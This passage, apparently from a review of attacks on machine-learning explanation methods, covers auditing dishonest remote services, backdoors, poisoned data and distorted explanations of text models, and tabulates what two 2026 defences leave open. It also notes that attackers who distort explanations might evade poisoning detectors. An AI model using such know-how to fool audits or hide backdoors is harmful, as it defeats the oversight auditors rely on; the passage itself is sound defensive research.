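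Such pairs are rare in real data, and an auditor who creates them must trust the system to treat them like real applications. Baniecki and Biecek describe work by Merrer and Trédan in which exposing a dishonest remote service took an impractically large number of queries. An evaluator who can get the model's weights should therefore compute the explanations directly and check that the model reproduces the service's actual decisions.

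### Attacks without a matching defence

In 2023, Baniecki and Biecek found no clear defence against four classes of attack: backdoors, poisoned data, attacks on explanations of language models, and attacks on concept-based explanations, which relate a prediction to an idea people recognise, such as stripes for "zebra". A year later, Noppel and Wressnegger knew of no work on checking training data or cleaning models specifically to prevent attacks on explanations, and none that investigated in depth how to detect altered models.

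The two 2026 defences narrow these gaps without closing them.

| Attack class | What the 2026 defences add | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | EnsembleSHAP can point to the trigger when it changes the prediction | Triggers that change only the explanation, and models that aren't random subspace ensembles |
| Poisoned data | xFedAlign limits the effect of false explanation summaries | False records in the training data or in the sample that SHAP uses |
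| Attacks on explanations of text | EnsembleSHAP can point to altered words when they change the prediction | Synonym swaps that change only the explanation |
| Attacks on concept-based explanations | Nothing | The whole class |

Noppel and Wressnegger expect that existing methods for removing ordinary backdoors would also remove some backdoors that target explanations. One such method alternates between retraining a model on clean data and removing some of its neurons, so that the model stops responding to the trigger. They are less sure that it would help when the alteration leaves every prediction unchanged. Some tools for finding poisoned data rely on explanations, so an attacker who can distort the explanations might also evade those tools.
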